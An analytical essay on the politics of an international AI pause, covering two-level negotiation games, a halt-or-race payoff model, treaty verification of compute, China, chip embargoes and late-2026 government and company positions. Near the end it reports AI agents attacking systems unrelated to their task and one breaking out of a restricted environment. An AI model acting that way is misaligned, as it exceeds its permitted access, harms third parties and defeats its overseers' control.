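*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one table, and the legislators, ministries, interest groups and voters who can block whatever the leader brings home sit at the other. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the agreements that the people at a country's domestic table would accept. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap. In the nuclear test ban talks, the lowest formal American demand was seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered at most three, so their positions did not overlap until they left out underground tests.

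A movement can enlarge its country's win-set by making it politically worse to have no agreement. Legislators weigh a treaty against having none, so senators who expect to lose votes by leaving AI uncontrolled will accept more kinds of deal. Ratification is still hard in the United States because it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

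Protest can also shrink a win-set. Putnam observes that politicising an issue often draws in people who worry less about the talks failing, as seems to have happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s. If a halt became a Democratic cause, some Republican senators who might have supported it quietly would probably vote against it. PauseAI's resistance to weak treaties protects the movement from capture but similarly leaves fewer treaties that supporters would accept. However, a small win-set helps a negotiator who can truthfully say that nothing weaker would pass at home, provided the other side wants a deal.

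Foreign pressure works best when part of the government being pressed already agrees with it. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted the policy it promised and used the foreign demands to win the argument at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured.

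Putnam calls this effect reverberation and expects it to be stronger between friendly countries, and stronger in economic talks than in military ones. Protests in Washington are therefore unlikely to change many minds in Beijing directly. A credible American offer might do more, by strengthening the position of any Chinese officials who already worry about losing control of AI.

### A small game

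Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to halt or race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. Higher numbers are better.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

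Now suppose that protests lower the American government's payoff from racing by 1.5. Racing then gives it 2.5 if China halts and 0.5 if China races, while halting still gives it 3 and 1. The United States therefore halts whatever China does, as it would for any reduction above 1. With a reduction below 1, it would still race. China has no such protests, so it races to get 4 instead of 3. This one-sided halt gives the United States 1 and China 4, and China has no reason to sign a treaty because the United States is stopping anyway.

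Suppose both governments come to believe that whoever wins the race might lose control of its own system, and this lowers the payoff from racing alone to 2.5. Each government is now better off halting if the other halts (3 rather than 2.5), but still better off racing if the other races (2 rather than 1). A joint halt is therefore stable once each side trusts the other to keep it, but a joint race is also stable.

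How much trust does that take? If *p* is the chance that the other side will halt, halting pays 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing pays 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Halting is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Two things could lower that threshold:

- **Inspections.** If they gave early warning of cheating, a country that halted while the other raced would lose less. Raising that payoff from 1 to 1.8 lowers the required confidence from 67% to 29%.
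- **Moderate protest.** A protest cost of 0.5 on American racing lowers the confidence Washington needs to 33%. It does nothing to China's own threshold, but it gives Beijing more reason to expect that the United States will halt.

In the version where both governments recognise the danger, strong protest in one country does bind both. If protest lowers the United States' payoff from racing by 1.5, the United States halts regardless of what China does. China then gets 3 by halting and 2.5 by racing, so it halts too.

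The numbers are illustrative, and real governments contain factions that would score the outcomes differently. The danger might also cross borders, which would make halting alone worse. If the payoff for halting alone fell from 1 to 0.5, each side would need to be 75% sure that the other would halt.

### PauseAI's five conditions

The table sets out the five conditions that da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs, and who they think could supply each.

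| Condition | Who would supply it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public mandate visible enough to reward leaders who sign | The movement | Polls favour restraint, but few people march |
| 2. Agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course | Mainly credible experts | Divided, with some company leaders favouring a slowdown but not a halt |
| 3. Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | The movement | Neither Washington nor Beijing backs a halt |
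| 4. A technical and legal framework ready to use | Mainly policy organisations | Detailed drafts exist |
| 5. The capacity to turn a triggering event into political action | The movement | Barely tested |

The claim that civil resistance can meet the third condition, binding all the countries that matter, is the hardest to accept. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, though it is making contacts there, and it can't create political will in Beijing from Berlin or London. Da Rui and Fournes expect holding out to become harder as more countries adopt controls. That pressure might sway Canada or Japan, but China and the United States are large enough to ignore most outside pressure.

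Their better argument is that a smaller power could convene the talks. Britain did so in November 2023 with the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China and the United States signed the same declaration on AI risks. British protesters could plausibly push their government to host another summit. But the Bletchley declaration was not binding, and a host country can't make the others accept limits.

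### What inspectors would have to do

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Under this draft, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's ceiling. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

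That limit is only about $500,000 worth of chips, but if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them can reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match one of today's 10^24-operation runs in nine days. The treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as computing power.

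*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the inspectors' work into three jobs. Watching declared data centres looks feasible because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort, and tracking new chips looks feasible because so few factories make them. Finding hidden chips is the first job to fail as the limit on computing power is lowered. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, but that is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times MIRI's limit.

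Sales records help to track chips but leave large gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, and governments could search harder.

Research would be even easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a separate MIRI paper, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. The paper lists 28 ways to check on researchers or discourage cheating, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews, and inspections at short notice. The chemical weapons treaty lets its members demand such inspections, but none ever has.

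Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. An early treaty would also be easier to enforce. Governments can interview a few tens of thousands of human researchers, but AI systems that do research are easier to copy and hide.

Some of the tools for monitoring a treaty could exist before the treaty does. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these checks within about a year and later use them to monitor an agreement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centres now, but the most demanding audits, which would detect deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

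Verification addresses the problem of trust, but it does not give governments a reason to want a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes substantial political will. Inspections could even reduce that will, because both governments would have to let foreigners into data centres that may also be used for military work.

### Pressure inside China

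China's constitution promises freedom of assembly, but a 1989 law requires protesters to get police permission, which the authorities rarely give to critics. Local protests over wages, housing and pollution are common and sometimes succeed. In 2007 residents of Xiamen persuaded officials to move a planned chemical plant to another city. The authorities are much less tolerant of campaigns that link cities or criticise national policy, and a movement for an AI halt would have to do both.

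The protests of November 2022 are the best evidence that public anger can influence Beijing anyway. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Within days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on many campuses. They held up blank sheets of paper, and some people in Shanghai called for President Xi Jinping to step down. Police detained some protesters. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its "zero-Covid" rules.

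The protests probably hastened China's decision to end zero-Covid, but they were not the only reason for it. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, a new variant was spreading faster than officials could contain it, and mass testing was draining local budgets. The protesters also wanted the state to end a policy that was hurting the economy, whereas an AI halt would require it to give up something it believes will help the economy and the army. And zero-Covid had kept people locked in their homes, while few Chinese people have suffered directly from frontier AI.

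In China, official concern may therefore matter more than protest. According to da Rui and Fournes, a 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to keep AI safe, and a 2025 government framework added loss of control to its list of risks. Leading Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. Da Rui and Fournes also say that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI in general but worried about catastrophes, though as campaigners for a treaty they have a reason to favor that reading.

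There is also evidence that China intends to race. Da Rui and Fournes mention reports that Beijing is preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it might oppose a halt now because that would freeze American superiority, or it might support one to stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

### Could the chip supply force a halt?

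If China won't agree to a halt, the United States and its allies could try to stop its frontier AI development by cutting off its chips. PauseAI lists stopping the chip supply as its second route to a halt, after a treaty. That supply depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, two in South Korea and one in the United States. Together, those four governments could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips.

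An embargo would not remove the chips already in China. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of about 1.12 million frontier chips there. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a tenth of them could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, PauseAI's ceiling, in about a day. Huawei would also keep making chips. An embargo would slow China more each year as competitors' hardware improved and China's wore out, but it would not halt Chinese development.

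An embargo on China alone would not stop American companies. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 to stay ahead, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. China can also retaliate. After it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech industries need, the United States agreed in late 2025 to suspend some of its own export rules.

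The embargo would be more useful if the United States had stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Tighter chip controls could lengthen that time, so the United States would give up less by halting alone. It could also offer to sell China chips, under inspection, in return for joining a treaty. Putnam calls such inducements side-payments. But China might see the controls as proof that the United States wanted to win, and become less willing to negotiate.

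### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

President Trump's tone on AI changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner (October 2026) reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg (November 2026) reported.

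His administration moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, around the time of a Chinese state visit in September. It also issued an accord that encourages companies to admit independent evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, praised both steps, but neither limits what anyone may train.

In early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would not stop them from training it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

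The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a halt, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it at once, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, in mid-2028.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models, measured by perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten.

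On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a general principle that developers would stop at each limit until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Whether it amounts to a halt depends on those details. A first limit just above today's models would stop development until the safeguards were ready, much as PauseAI wants, while a distant limit would change nothing for years. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

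Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which its chief science officer published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

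Anthropic wants to slow AI development, which it calls "pacing", but in November Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful systems first. He proposed a law with safety tests, evaluators inside companies and speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without control. His ideas met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

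### Protest, warnings or incidents?

Company leaders mostly attribute their change of position to events inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began Anthropic's campaign, Amodei (2026) says he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. According to its November statement, OpenAI also suspended work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a restricted environment. Employees had also applied pressure, and Constantin traces OpenAI's proposal partly to a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies.

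Executives have reasons to prefer that account, since few would admit to giving in to demonstrators, but the dates support it. Amodei published his essay before the American walkout of 20 October. Pachocki's proposal was in the news two days after PauseAI's London rally, too soon for the rally to have prompted it.

Public opinion may have had more influence on politicians. Trump became friendlier to guardrails around the midterm elections of 3 November, when polls showed that most voters wanted AI rules. That is consistent with PauseAI's view that leaders respond to a visible mandate, but his tone had begun to change in early October, after the incidents and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. Nobody has separated the effect of public opinion from that of the incidents and warnings, and campaigners may have helped to keep the warnings in the news.

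The autumn's incidents also partly tested da Rui and Fournes' prediction that a frightening event would create an opportunity for a treaty. They led to company proposals, draft laws and perhaps the hotline, but no government of a leading AI state called for a halt. Da Rui and Fournes could reply that the movement was still too small to use the opportunity. A worse incident might produce a different response, especially if it frightened the Chinese government as much as the US government.
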